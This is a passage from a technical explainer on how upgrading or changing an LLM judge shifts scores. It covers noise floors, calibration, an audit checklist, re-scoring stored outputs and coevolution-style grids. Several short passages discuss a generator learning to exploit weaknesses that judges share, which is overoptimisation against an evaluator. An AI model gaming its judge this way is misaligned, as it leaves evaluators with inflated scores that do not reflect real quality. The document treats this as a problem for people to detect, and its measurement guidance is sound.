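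Zhang and Yang prove the general case. Let u be the difference between two outputs' assessments. The judge scores the first output higher when w · u is positive. For B and C, u is (−2, 4), which gives 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 4 = 1 under the old weights and 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 4 = −0.8 under the new ones, so the pair trades places. Unless the new weights are proportional to the old ones, a sufficiently varied set of outputs will contain such pairs. If they are proportional, with w_new = c × w_old and c above zero, an exact conversion exists:

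h(s) = g_new(c × (g_old⁻¹(s) − b_old) + b_new)

The conversion recovers the old total, removes the old offset, rescales the result, and applies the new offset and scale.

The model assumes that both judges assess an output alike and differ only in how they combine the assessments, which is often untrue. Zhang and Yang had another language model compare the judges' written reasons wherever the score had changed by at least one point. The reasons were the same in substance, and only the score differed, in 46% of cases for one upgrade and in 19% and 16% for the other two. Nobody checked the comparing model against people, but its results suggest that new versions of a judge often notice different defects.

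### Three upgrades tested on the same proposals

The main experiment used 348 machine-learning research proposals derived from conference submissions, along with reviewers' scores and the defects they had confirmed. Forty-eight proposals served as anchors: 12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. The other 300 formed the pool. Zhang and Yang stored the exact weights of six open-weight judges, an old and a new version from each of three families, and gave all six judges the same prompt. They ran the work in six stages and fixed each stage's prompts, analysis code and decision rules before generating any judge output for it. They logged 17 later amendments.

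The table gives shifts and separation in standard deviations. Separation is the gap between the average scores of clean and flawed anchors. Kendall's τ measures how closely the two judges' rankings of the pool agree.

| Upgrade | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Separation | τ, old against new | Turnover in top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 | 0.61 | 37% |
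| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 to 3.92 | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 | 0.18 | 59% |

The new Qwen judge was more lenient than the old one by about the same amount on both sets, and it was better at separating clean proposals from flawed ones.

Gemma's average shift on the pool was small and statistically compatible with zero because large shifts in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old one on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest, but 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the top third. This was probably an improvement, since the old version had scored flawed proposals too highly and the new one tracked reviewers' soundness scores best of all six judges, with a correlation of 0.59 against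 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. Even if the new judge is better, its scores can't be compared directly with the old one's.

Mistral 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score, which left 86% of pairs tied. It still wrote a distinct justification for each proposal. When its only task was to list defects, it listed more for flawed anchors than for clean ones, which the old judge had not done. The failure occurred when the model turned its assessment into a number. Changing the temperature made no difference. Rewording the rubric without changing its meaning raised the standard deviation of the anchor scores from 0.31 to 0.53, still below the old judge's 0.94.

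The release notes did not indicate this. Red Hat AI's model page for *Mistral-Small-3.2-24B-Instruct-2506*, which reproduces them, describes a minor update that should match or slightly improve on the previous version, and shows its Arena-Hard score rising from 20% to 43%. A test on other material would not have revealed the problem either. On 48 pieces of code, half with an injected bug, Mistral 3.2 was 0.79 standard deviations more lenient than its predecessor but separated good code from bad almost as well. The Qwen upgrade had shifted clearly on proposals but showed no detectable shift on code. Anchors therefore have to come from the task that the judge will score.

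Zhang and Yang also tested whether the newer judges simply knew more about the subject. They gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same packet of facts about each proposal. The gap between versions shrank by only 0.06 standard deviations, and packets of irrelevant facts reduced it at least as much. Lists of defects seemed to help in an exploratory analysis, but a preregistered repeat with Mistral showed no effect. The fact packets covered only about 5% of the defects that reviewers had confirmed, so evidence chosen by experts might shrink the gap more. So far, these results give little reason to expect that extra context in the prompt will restore the old scores.

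In another experiment, a separate model revised 40 proposals over six rounds using a judge's feedback. Scores rose by 0.30 standard deviations. There was no sign that the gain was specific to that judge, but the test could have missed a judge-specific advantage below about 0.26. Six rounds of gentle revision apply far less pressure than a training run, so the result offers little reassurance about overoptimisation.

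### Measuring the noise floor

The same judge can score the same output differently on another run, so some outputs would change rank even if the team replaced the judge with an identical copy. Running each version twice measures this noise. Zhang and Yang scored the pool twice with each of the six judges and calculated τ between the two runs.

| Upgrade | Old judge, two runs | New judge, two runs | Old against new |
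|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.18 |

In every upgrade, the old and new versions of the judge agreed with each other less than either agreed with itself. The margin was small for Qwen and large for Gemma. The old Mistral judge was itself erratic, with 38% of its top 30% changing between its two runs.

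The turnover figures need the same correction. Zhang and Yang recalculated turnover alongside the repeat runs and got about 38% for Qwen, 52% for Gemma and 34% for Mistral. Subtracting the average turnover between two runs of one version leaves roughly 12, 35 and 14 percentage points due to the upgrade. The recalculated Mistral figure is far below the original 59%, perhaps because the tie-breaking rule decides most of the selection when 93% of the scores are equal. The share of identical scores is much better evidence of the collapse than turnover.

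A repeat run is still necessary at temperature zero. In the software-migration tests of *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a judge at temperature zero changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items.

### Converting old scores to the new scale

If the origin has moved, the team can convert its old scores instead of scoring everything again. Zhang and Yang tried the simplest formula, new = γ × old + δ, estimating γ and δ from 24 anchors. They preregistered a requirement that the formula remove at least two-thirds of the average gap on other proposals, and it failed for both Qwen and Gemma. For Qwen, it replaced a gap of 0.18 standard deviations with one of 0.20 in the opposite direction. For Gemma, it widened the gap from 0.06 to 0.74. The old Gemma judge had given every anchor a score between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to estimate γ reliably.

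Random samples from the pool worked better for Qwen. With 80 proposals, the formula typically removed 81% of the average gap for Qwen, compared with 25% for Gemma.

Correcting the average does little to correct the scores of individual proposals. Even when Zhang and Yang fitted the formula to the full pool, it reduced the standard deviation of the gaps between old and new scores only from 1.14 to 1.06 for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma. For Gemma, this is good evidence that the old and new scores rank the proposals differently, because the gaps were largely repeatable, with a correlation of 0.81 between two passes. For Qwen, the correlation was only 0.25, so much of the remaining variation was noise that no formula could have removed.

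The formula's failure is also stronger evidence than Gemma's sign reversal, because a judge that only stretched the scale would also be stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, and a slope above 1 would correct for that.

A formula that preserves order can't change which old scores are in the top 30%. It can correct decisions at a fixed threshold and help when a team combines converted old scores with some new ones. Zhang and Yang simulated this combination for a team that wants the new judge's top 30% but can re-score only some of the proposals. They compared methods that re-scored the same number of proposals, measuring the share of the new judge's top 30% that each one recovered.

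For Qwen, unadjusted old scores recovered 78% of the selection. *Isotonic calibration*, which fits a rising step function to the anchors, recovered 83%. A Bayesian method that combined calibration with more re-scoring recovered between 90% and 94% with budgets of 80 to 150 calls. But reviewers gave higher ratings to the proposals chosen by isotonic calibration, whose average soundness score fell 0.32 points short of the best possible, compared with 0.46 for the Bayesian selection. The team therefore has to decide whether its goal is to match the new judge or to choose good proposals. For Gemma, unadjusted scores already chose proposals almost as sound as the best possible selection, because the changes mostly occurred away from the selection boundary.

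In the Mistral results, one conversion method predicted the new scores with an average error of only 0.06 points, by far the best result for any upgrade. This good fit is misleading, because the scores were easy to predict when nearly all of them were the same number.

A team with human labels can instead calibrate each judge version against them. *LLM Judges as Raters*, the essay-scoring audit, tested this on an upgrade that lowered the average mark by 133 points out of 1,000. A school that changed judges between two equally able year groups would have seen writing marks fall steeply. Correcting each version's average with 100 human-marked essays reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points across different samples of essays. More complex methods offered little benefit. With 100 essays, a linear formula left a typical error of 154 points and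 the correction to the average left 160, but the samples were too small to show which was better. Matching the whole distribution of marks overfitted and left an error of 178.

The calibration applies only to the rubric it was fitted on. When the judges gave each essay one overall mark instead of five separate ones, their severity shifted by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human marks, and some became harsher while others became more lenient.

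### The audit, step by step

Zhang and Yang turn their three kinds of change into an audit of about 200 judge calls. With a repeat run for each version, the summariser team would carry it out as follows:

1. Record the candidate's exact version, the publishing threshold and the audit's own limits before scoring anything.
2. Choose 48 anchors from the task, with 12 clearly good summaries, 12 with known flaws and 24 ordinary ones.
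3. Score every anchor twice with the old judge and twice with the candidate, which takes 4 × 48 = 192 calls.
4. Apply the checks below from top to bottom.
5. If a result falls close to its limit, repeat the check on a larger random sample of ordinary outputs.

| Check | The candidate fails if | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | More than half of its scores are the same value, or separation is below 0.30 | Withhold the candidate |
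| Order | τ between old and new is lower than τ for both repeat runs | Re-score stored outputs, or keep the old judge |
| Origin | The two judges disagree on acceptance for more than 10% of the anchors | Calibrate old scores on the anchors |

Suppose the candidate's most common score makes up 29% of its results and its separation is 2.1. Its τ with the old judge is 0.74, and the repeat runs give 0.72 and 0.78. It passes the first two checks. If the two judges' scores fall on opposite sides of the publishing threshold for 7 of the 48 anchors, or 15%, the team can install the candidate after calibrating the old scores.

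The resolution check needs both of its conditions. When Zhang and Yang resampled the anchors, low separation alone flagged the collapsed Mistral judge only 51% of the time. With the second condition added, samples of 32 anchors always flagged it. For the working open-weight judges, 16 to 24 anchors reproduced the full verdict at least 94% of the time. Fixing the numbers of good and flawed anchors is essential because 62% of random samples of eight anchors lacked the mix needed to calculate separation.

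The order check is harder to apply. All three upgrades fail it, yet Zhang and Yang treat Qwen mainly as a moved origin, which calls for calibration. The choice between calibrating and re-scoring should depend on the size of the drop and how the scores are used. A loop that ranks outputs, as best-of-n does, needs re-scoring after any clear drop below the noise floor. If the scores only decide whether a summary passes, calibration may be enough after a small drop.

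The same audit is worth running when only the judge's prompt changes. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* (Zhu, 2026) scored the same eight stored outputs with three successive versions of a judge prompt, and the average scores were 0, 8 and 10 out of 10.

### Tests on hosted judges, and limits

After fixing the limits for separation and acceptance, Zhang and Yang applied them to two pairs of hosted models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors. Separation stayed high, at 3.11, and the judges disagreed on acceptance for 12.5% of the anchors, so under their rule the scores needed calibration. To check this, the researchers scored 220 pool proposals and found a larger shift of 0.73 standard deviations, with 33% disagreement. Calibration on the anchors cut the disagreement to 19% but, as expected, left the top 30% unchanged.

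In the other pair, DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro replaced its smaller V4 Flash. The new judge was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient, and separation rose from 1.78 to 2.12. Under the rule, it again needed calibration. Zhang and Yang didn't score the pool with this pair, so they tested only the diagnosis. Neither test included the order check as part of the rule.

The evidence for the specific limits is thin. Zhang and Yang chose them by convention and wrote them down after some of the data existed. Any acceptance limit between 2% and 12% would have given the same results on the three open-weight upgrades. Three upgrades and two hosted pairs are too few to estimate how often the audit will be wrong. The audit is also untested in the field on a change of model family, which caused more disruption than an upgrade within a family. In comparisons between families, the median τ was 0.30 and the average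 score moved by up to 1.6 standard deviations.

Anchors can also misstate the size of a shift. They overstated it nearly threefold for Gemma and understated it for GPT-5.5. Acceptance disagreement on the anchors was 6 in 48 (95% interval about 6% to 25%), so sampling error alone doesn't explain the 33% disagreement on the pool. The anchor set overrepresents clear cases by design, and judges tend to agree on those. A team that needs to know the size of a shift, not just which remedy to use, should measure it on a random sample of ordinary outputs.

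### Newer judges are not always stricter or better

Upgrading a judge can make it harsher or more lenient. Of the five upgrades in Zhang and Yang's study, three made the judge more lenient on average. The essay-scoring audit found a similar mixture. Both versions in each of five pairs marked the same 977 Portuguese essays three times, and all five differences were larger than chance would explain. Weighted kappa, in the table, measures agreement with human marks and penalises large disagreements more heavily.

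| Version change | Change in average mark, out of 1,000 | Weighted kappa | Correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 to 0.25 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 to 0.33 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | 0.38 to 0.38 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

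Sonnet became more lenient at one step and much stricter at the next. Correlation never fell, so a team that checked only correlation would have seen Sonnet 4.6 as a slight improvement, even though its marks had moved further from the human ones. All these judges ran on one hosting service, and part of each shift may come from that service's software rather than the model.

Yang and colleagues, who named the evaluator-replacement ambiguity, tested whether upgrades make judges more accurate, using four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases on four datasets. Going from 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters raised Qwen3's accuracy from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading answer pairs, and raised it less on human votes from Chatbot Arena. Those were the only two of 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions that remained significant after correction for multiple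 testing. None of the nine MiniMax comparisons was significant even before correction. On another set of paired answers, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge was slightly less accurate than the 1.7-billion one (76.9% against 77.9%).

Higher accuracy didn't eliminate bias either. The newest MiniMax judge still changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Repeated votes helped little because a judge tends to repeat its errors. Five votes raised the smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Debates between a weak judge and a strong one changed the results by up to 32 points. Some of that gain may come from the parser, which counted every unreadable first verdict as a vote for the first answer and kept no record of how often this happened.

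Judges with similar accuracy can also make opposite kinds of error. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models check 600 answers against known solutions. Average accuracy was 96.5%, but the share of errors that came from accepting wrong answers differed between models by up to 56 percentage points. At that accuracy a judge makes only about 21 errors, so the share is imprecise for any single model. Still, an optimiser can exploit a judge that accepts wrong answers much more easily than one that rejects correct answers, so the team should count the two kinds of error separately on its anchors.

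A new judge may also get verdicts wrong that the old one got right. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, kept two prompts fixed and upgraded the models that graded how relevant a passage was to a search query. Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini lowered exact agreement with people from 56% to 36% on one test set when the prompt asked directly for a grade, but raised it from 39% to 45% when the prompt was based on a rubric.

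With the direct prompt, that upgrade lost correct grades on 28% of passages across both test sets, while replacing Gemini 3.7 Flash with 3.8 lost them on only 2.3%. Yu and colleagues describe these figures as shares of the old judge's correct grades, but they must be shares of all passages, because agreement fell by about 20 points. Even the upgrade from Llama 3 to 3.1, which greatly improved agreement, lost correct grades on 6.7% of passages. The researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash, the newest of the Gemini Flash judges, classify the losses across that family's versions. With the rubric prompt, it found that in 18% of cases the newer judge had reasoned soundly but given a score that contradicted its reasoning. Mistral 3.2 had similarly listed defects correctly but given the wrong score.

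The summariser team can look for such losses by listing every anchor that the old judge marked correctly and the candidate marked wrongly. If the old judge marked 80 of 100 anchors correctly and the candidate marked 84, the candidate may have gained ten and lost six. If all six are summaries of medical posts, the team may prefer to keep the old judge for those posts until it has fixed the problem.

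## Re-scoring stored outputs to separate judge shift from output change

When the summariser team installs a new judge, the new scores on its progress chart are not directly comparable with the old ones. The team can fix this by running the new judge on the old summaries, provided it kept enough material to repeat the judging.

### What to store

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) withdraws the main claim of an earlier preprint. The preprint studied teams of three AI agents that plan a trip together, with one agent holding false details such as the wrong destination. It reported that showing every agent its teammates' full outputs raised the hallucination rate from 0.492 to 0.658. Rodrigues later realised that the judge might have penalised an agent for pointing out that the booking record named the wrong city. Nobody can re-score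 the preprint's runs to check this, because the files contain only the judge's summary of each output. A later round of experiments saved the full outputs, and Rodrigues re-scored 1,832 of them.

| What to store | Why re-scoring needs it |
|---|---|
| The prompt, with any system prompt and attached documents | The new judge has to see the same task |
| The full output, or an agent's full transcript | A summary or excerpt may omit what the new judge looks for |
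| The generator's exact version and sampling settings | They show which outputs belong together and allow a repeat run |
| Every candidate, if the system picked one of several | The new judge might have picked a different one |
| The judge version | Each score has to go with the judge that gave it |
| The judge's raw reply | It separates a change of verdict from a parsing fault |
| Files, web pages and test results that the judge saw | The new judge needs the same evidence |

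Rodrigues's later records were still incomplete because the field for the agents' model was empty and the project's notes gave only aliases. The generator's version matters in published comparisons too. In its report on an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI notes that its figures for earlier models come from those models' latest versions and may differ from the figures at launch.

For a hosted judge, the team should also save the fingerprint, a code that some services return with each reply to identify their configuration. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), a paper on comparing language models, checked the fingerprint on every call to the judge used for its main results.

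Raw replies help a team explain a shift it has found. Zhang and Yang's Mistral judge gave nearly every proposal the same score, and they could rule out a parsing fault because all 252 replies they checked had parsed correctly. Partial scores help too. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, the same eight outputs averaged 0, 8 and 10 under three judge prompts. The judge had marked all eight as breaking the required format under the earliest prompt, but none under the later two.

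The archive should also keep old scores. The Red Queen Gödel Machine deletes them from its search totals after a judge change, but a team needs both the old and new scores to measure the judge shift.

### When to run the task again

Re-scoring stored outputs is enough when the team only wants to know how another judge would score them and has saved everything that judge needs to see. If the generator's tools, instructions or number of attempts change, the team needs new runs, because the stored outputs don't reflect those changes.

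A new run is also necessary if the judge influenced the work. Suppose a coding agent revised its program after reading the old judge's comments. A new judge can score the finished program, but its comments might have led the agent to write a different one. In other cases, the team can repeat just part of the task. If a new rubric requires the program to handle large files, the team can test the saved program on large files without running the agent again.

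Agents that search the web are harder to retest fairly because the pages change. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse et al., 2025) uses a frozen set of web pages, so an agent tested next year can search the same material as one tested today.

Best-of-n sampling can bias the comparison even when the team has saved everything. Selection favors summaries that the old judge happened to overrate, and a new set of scores with independent errors won't favor them in the same way. Suppose the true quality of eight candidates has a standard deviation of 10 points and the judge's random error has a standard deviation of 5. The winner's score is then about 3.2 points too high on average, so an equally lenient new judge with independent errors would seem about 3.2 points stricter. The team can avoid this by re-scoring all eight candidates, or by comparing the new judge's scores with a second set from the old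 judge that wasn't used for selection. The second set still leaves some bias if the old judge repeats its errors.

### Splitting a gain between the generator and the judge

Suppose the team now marks summaries out of 100. The old generator averaged 62 under the old judge, and the new generator averages 71 under the new one. Both generators summarised the same 400 posts, so the team can also score the old summaries with the new judge and the new summaries with the old judge.

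| | Old generator | New generator | Generator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 62 | 64 | +2 |
| New judge | 68 | 71 | +3 |
| Judge shift | +6 | +7 | |

The headline score rose 9 points, from 62 to 71. Of these, 2 to 3 points come from the summaries and 6 to 7 from the judge, depending on which change is counted first. Counting the generator change first attributes 2 points to the summaries and 7 to the judge, while counting the judge change first attributes 3 to the summaries and 6 to the judge.

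The one-point difference between these splits is the *interaction*, (71 − 68) − (64 − 62) = 1. The new judge may detect an improvement that the old one missed, or its weaknesses may favor the new summaries. It may also just spread scores more widely. The formula new = 1.5 × old − 25 turns 62 into 68 and 64 into 71, so this alone could account for the whole interaction.

If the team has to publish a single split, it can average the two, which gives 2.5 points to the generator and 6.5 to the judge. The average is misleading when the interaction is large, and the team can avoid this by publishing the generator's change in score under each judge. For example, a generator that loses 3 points under the old judge and gains 8 under the new one also averages +2.5, which hides the fact that its score fell under one judge and rose under the other.

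As with the anchors, the standard errors should come from *paired* differences, calculated post by post. Suppose the 400 scores in each cell have a standard deviation of 20. Treating two cells as independent samples gives a standard error of √(20²/400 + 20²/400) = 1.41 for the difference between their means. But a confusing post tends to lower both scores, and subtracting post by post removes this shared variation. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 20 between generators and 9 between judges, and the interaction has one of 12.6, dividing each by √400 gives these results:

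| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's gain, old judge | 2 | 1.00 | 0.0 to 4.0 |
| Generator's gain, new judge | 3 | 1.00 | 1.0 to 5.0 |
| Judge shift, old summaries | 6 | 0.45 | 5.1 to 6.9 |
| Judge shift, new summaries | 7 | 0.45 | 6.1 to 7.9 |
| Interaction | 1 | 0.63 | −0.2 to 2.2 |

The judge shift is clear, but the gain under the old judge is borderline and the interaction could be zero. If each generator wrote several summaries per post, the team should average their scores before subtracting, because summaries of the same post are not independent. The intervals don't include variation between training runs.

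### A gain that both judges report can still be false

Comparing scores within each row of the table removes the judge shift, but it cannot show that the remaining 2 to 3 points are a real improvement. The judges may share a weakness that the generator has learned to exploit. If both overrate long summaries and the new generator writes longer ones, the gain will appear in both rows. A shared weakness is most likely when the judges use the same rubric or come from the same model family.

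Even judges from different companies can share a fault. In the runs that Rodrigues could re-score, the original judge's scores had shown a rise of 0.265 in the hallucination rate when agents saw each other's outputs. Three judges from three vendors then checked six facts in every output and recorded whether the agent asserted a wrong value or attributed it to someone else. Counting both as hallucinations, as the original judge had, gave a rise of 0.200. Counting only the assertions gave a change of −0.021, with a 95% interval from −0.046 to 0.004.

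Most of the apparent effect therefore remained after the change of judges and disappeared only when Rodrigues changed what counted as a hallucination. Humans have not yet checked the three judges' labels, and some later tests with other prompts and new trials found small increases. But 0.200 and −0.021 both come from the same labels on the same outputs, so the difference between them doesn't depend on which judge was more lenient.

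The summariser team needs a row from outside this family of judges. Suppose its fixed reference, which it has checked against human labels, gives the old generator 55. The new generator's score could go three ways:

| | Old generator | New generator | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 62 | 64 | +2 |
| New judge | 68 | 71 | +3 |
| Fixed reference, if it rises | 55 | 58 | +3 |
| Fixed reference, if it stays level | 55 | 55 | 0 |
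| Fixed reference, if it falls | 55 | 51 | −4 |

A rise to 58 is evidence of a real improvement in whatever the reference measures. The 3-point gain matches the gain on the judge's scale only by coincidence, because a point on one scale need not equal a point on the other.

A flat reference score is harder to interpret. The generator may have learned to please the judges, or it may have improved in a way that the reference doesn't measure. The reference may also be too imprecise to detect a gain. With a standard error of 1 point, a measured gain of zero is compatible with a true gain of almost 2 points. The team could score more posts, or ask people to compare pairs of old and new summaries without knowing which is which.

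If the reference score falls to 51, overoptimisation is the likely cause, and the team should not release the new generator based on the judges' scores. Before attributing the drop to overoptimisation, the team should rule out a technical fault, such as a new output format that the reference's parser can't read.

### A leaderboard that re-scored its history

SpeechMap is a public project that tests whether language models will help write contentious speech. It replaced its judge, GPT-4o, with Grok-4.1-fast, mainly to save money, and the average cost of judging a model fell from $9.91 to $0.66. In 2026, the new judge re-scored about 569,000 stored responses from 269 models.

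The share of responses that fully complied with the request fell only slightly, from 63.76% to 63.62%. About 5% of the verdicts changed, but most of the changes cancelled out. The new judge moved 11,095 responses from "complete" to "evasive" and 9,637 the other way.

Individual models' scores moved much further than the average shift of 0.14 points. Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini rose from 53.7% to 64.3%, while Google's Gemma 3 27B fell from 82.5% to 74.6%, so the gap between them shrank from 28.8 points to 10.3 even though their outputs were unchanged. The largest gains were mostly among older, smaller models with messier responses. Anthropic's score as a laboratory fell from 42.9 to 39.3, and it dropped from 19th place to 20th, swapping with Alibaba. Subtracting the average shift from every model's score would have corrected almost none of these changes.

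The average shift was small partly because one of SpeechMap's criteria for choosing the judge was that overall scores should not move far. Its accuracy test also favoured the candidate judges. The project started from 400 responses labelled by GPT-4o, reviewed 60 on which the candidates broadly disagreed with those labels, and changed some labels towards the candidates' consensus. These changes inevitably raised every candidate's accuracy. The full re-scoring is better evidence, and because SpeechMap kept the old verdicts, anyone can repeat the comparison.

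Teams can also recalculate scores after redefining a measure. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a new measure of how reliably agents use the command line, based on failures per call. Many models' scores shifted, and Arena promised to publish recalculated scores. A recalculation like this needs a log of every call, not just a single score per session.

### From two judges to a grid

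After several updates, the team can extend the table to every generator and every judge. In this example, the team trained g1 against judge j0, g2 against j1 and g3 against j2, and installed the next judge after each run. The scores it published at the time are in bold.

| | g0 | g1 | g2 | g3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| j0 | **62** | 64 | 66 | 66 |
| j1 | 68 | **71** | 73 | 72 |
| j2 | 65 | 69 | **73** | 74 |
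| j3 | 70 | 73 | 76 | **76** |

The published scores rose by 14 points, but the gain under any single judge was at most 9. The last published rise, from 73 to 76, came entirely from the change of judge, because j3 gives g2 and g3 the same score. Only j2, the judge that g3 was trained against, scores g3 higher than g2. If that pattern held on a larger sample, it would suggest that g3 had learned little beyond j2's preferences.

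Grids like this come from research on coevolution, in which two populations of programs evolve against each other. If pursuers and evaders both get faster, the pursuers' success rate may stay level. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) describes a remedy that Cliff and Miller proposed in 1995. After a run ended, they matched the best individual of each generation against the best opponents of its own and every earlier generation. They drew the results as a grid of shaded cells, called a CIAO plot for "current individual versus ancestral opponents". Steady progress should appear as smooth shading, and regular cycling as diagonal bands.

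A CIAO plot fills only half of the grid, which for the summariser team would be new summaries scored by old judges. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) describes the *master tournament* of Nolfi and Floreano (1998), which also includes later opponents and so fills the other half. For the team, that half would be old summaries scored by new judges. It is usually easier to fill because it needs only stored outputs and the current judge.

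Real grids rarely match the ideal patterns. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 CIAO plots in the literature. Eight had smooth shading, four were nearly uniform, ten had an irregular, tartan-like patchwork, and none had regular bands. Some researchers had interpreted the patchwork as evidence of cycling. Cartlidge and Bullock evolved players of rock-paper-scissors and showed that both irregular cycling and random drift can produce it. A team with a patchy grid should therefore read some of the outputs before deciding what happened.

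Beating earlier opponents from the same run doesn't prove general improvement either. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) describes a stricter test that uses opponents from a separate run as a validation set. The summariser team could similarly add a row for a judge that another team developed from different data.

The fixed reference also has a precedent in Noble and Watson (2001), who, according to the review of landmark articles, added unchanging, hand-written poker strategies to the opponents of their evolving players. But the players competed against these strategies during evolution and could adapt to them, so the strategies were not a reference measure in the sense used here. The review raises a similar concern that individuals that have to beat their ancestors may become specialists in doing so. The grid should therefore stay out of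 training.

### Re-scoring on a limited budget

A full grid for 12 generators, 6 judges and 400 posts takes 28,800 judge calls. It takes fewer calls to have each new judge score only the newest generator and the one before it, then add up the gains. In the grid above, g1 beats g0 by 3 points under j1, g2 beats g1 by 4 under j2, and g3 ties with g2 under j3, for a total gain of 7. But the errors also accumulate, so if each gain has an independent standard error of 1 point, the sum of three has a standard error of about 1.7. Scoring g0 directly under the current judge every few updates provides a check on the total, and here it gives a gain of 6.

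The team can also re-score a sample of the posts, which it should choose at random and keep the same for every generator so that the differences stay paired. Re-scoring only the top summaries would bias the estimate for the same reason that re-scoring best-of-n winners does. Zhang and Yang's simulation addressed a different problem, finding the new judge's favourites with few calls.

Stratified sampling is useful when the judge shift differs between types of post. Suppose 90% of the posts are everyday ones, on which the new judge is 5 points more lenient, and 10% are medical ones, on which it is 15 points more lenient. The average shift is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6. With a standard deviation of 8.5 within each type, 100 re-scored summaries give these standard errors:

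| Sample of 100 | Average shift | Shift on medical posts |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with about 10 medical posts | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 50 everyday and 50 medical posts | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The stratified sample gives a much better estimate of the shift for medical posts and a slightly worse estimate of the average shift. Without weighting by real traffic, its average shift would be 10 instead of 6.

An expensive judge can check a small part of the data. In its controlled studies, *Scoring What Matters* used two cheaper judges to score every response and a third on only four prompts from each group. It reports the third judge's results separately as an audit, because so few prompts can't represent the whole collection.

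### When the old judge is no longer available

If a provider withdraws the old judge before it has scored the new summaries, the team can't obtain the 64 in the original table. It can still calculate the generator's gain under the new judge, 71 − 68 = 3, and the judge shift on the old summaries, 68 − 62 = 6. These add up to the full 9 points, but the team can't calculate the interaction or find out whether the old judge would also have scored the new summaries higher. When a provider announces a withdrawal, the team should have the old judge score the latest generator's outputs while that judge is still available.

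Losing the old outputs is worse than losing the old judge, because a new judge can re-score saved outputs. Steel.dev's *DRACO* (2026), a leaderboard for systems that write research reports, lists scores from three judges because the benchmark's original judge, Gemini-3-Pro, is no longer available. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% in Anthropic's own test, judged by Claude Opus 4.6, and 58.8% in OpenRouter's test, judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The 21.6-point gap may reflect both the judges and the way each company ran the model. Running both judges on the same saved reports would separate these effects, but a reader can't separate them from the percentages alone. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic found that changing the judge moved scores by 10 to 25 points but preserved the order of the systems.

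Human judges cannot re-score old outputs by the standards they held last month. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, dealt with this by repeating an unchanged item. In their study, 63 researchers at Duke University rated research ideas from 0 to 10 in two waves, typically about three weeks apart. In each wave, every participant rated six AI-generated ideas and the same human-written control idea. Between the waves, the team tuned a model judge to the first ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second wave.

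The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second wave, but the control idea's rating rose by 0.44. Zhang, Wang and Chen therefore calculated a *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in the control from the change in the AI ideas:

(AI ideas, wave 2 − AI ideas, wave 1) − (control, wave 2 − control, wave 1)

They did this separately for each participant and averaged the results. The gain disappeared, with a corrected change of −0.156 points (95% interval −0.766 to 0.454).

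The raw gain is therefore no longer good evidence that the tuning worked, but the study doesn't show that the tuning failed, because the interval includes improvements larger than the original 0.29. The control's rise was also uncertain (interval −0.12 to 1.01), so it may not reflect a real change in standards.

The correction also assumes that ratings of the AI ideas would have drifted as much as the control's. This is doubtful because the control came from a published paper and scored much higher than the AI ideas. On average, 2.78 of the six AI ideas appeared in both waves, which allows a rough check. Leaving out these repeats raised the uncorrected gain from 0.29 to 0.57, which implies that participants' ratings of them hardly changed. If so, the control overstated the drift for AI ideas. But the corrected gain for the ideas that weren't repeated was only 0.12, and the reported averages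 are too coarse to settle the question.

More control ideas would have made the result more precise. The change in a participant's rating of the single control had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, nearly as large as the 2.4 for the corrected differences. With four controls per participant, the standard error of the corrected change might have fallen from 0.31 to about 0.19, assuming independent errors. When the summariser team asks people to rate new summaries, it should mix in several old ones of similar quality, without telling the raters which ones are old.

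## Detecting unannounced changes in the judge

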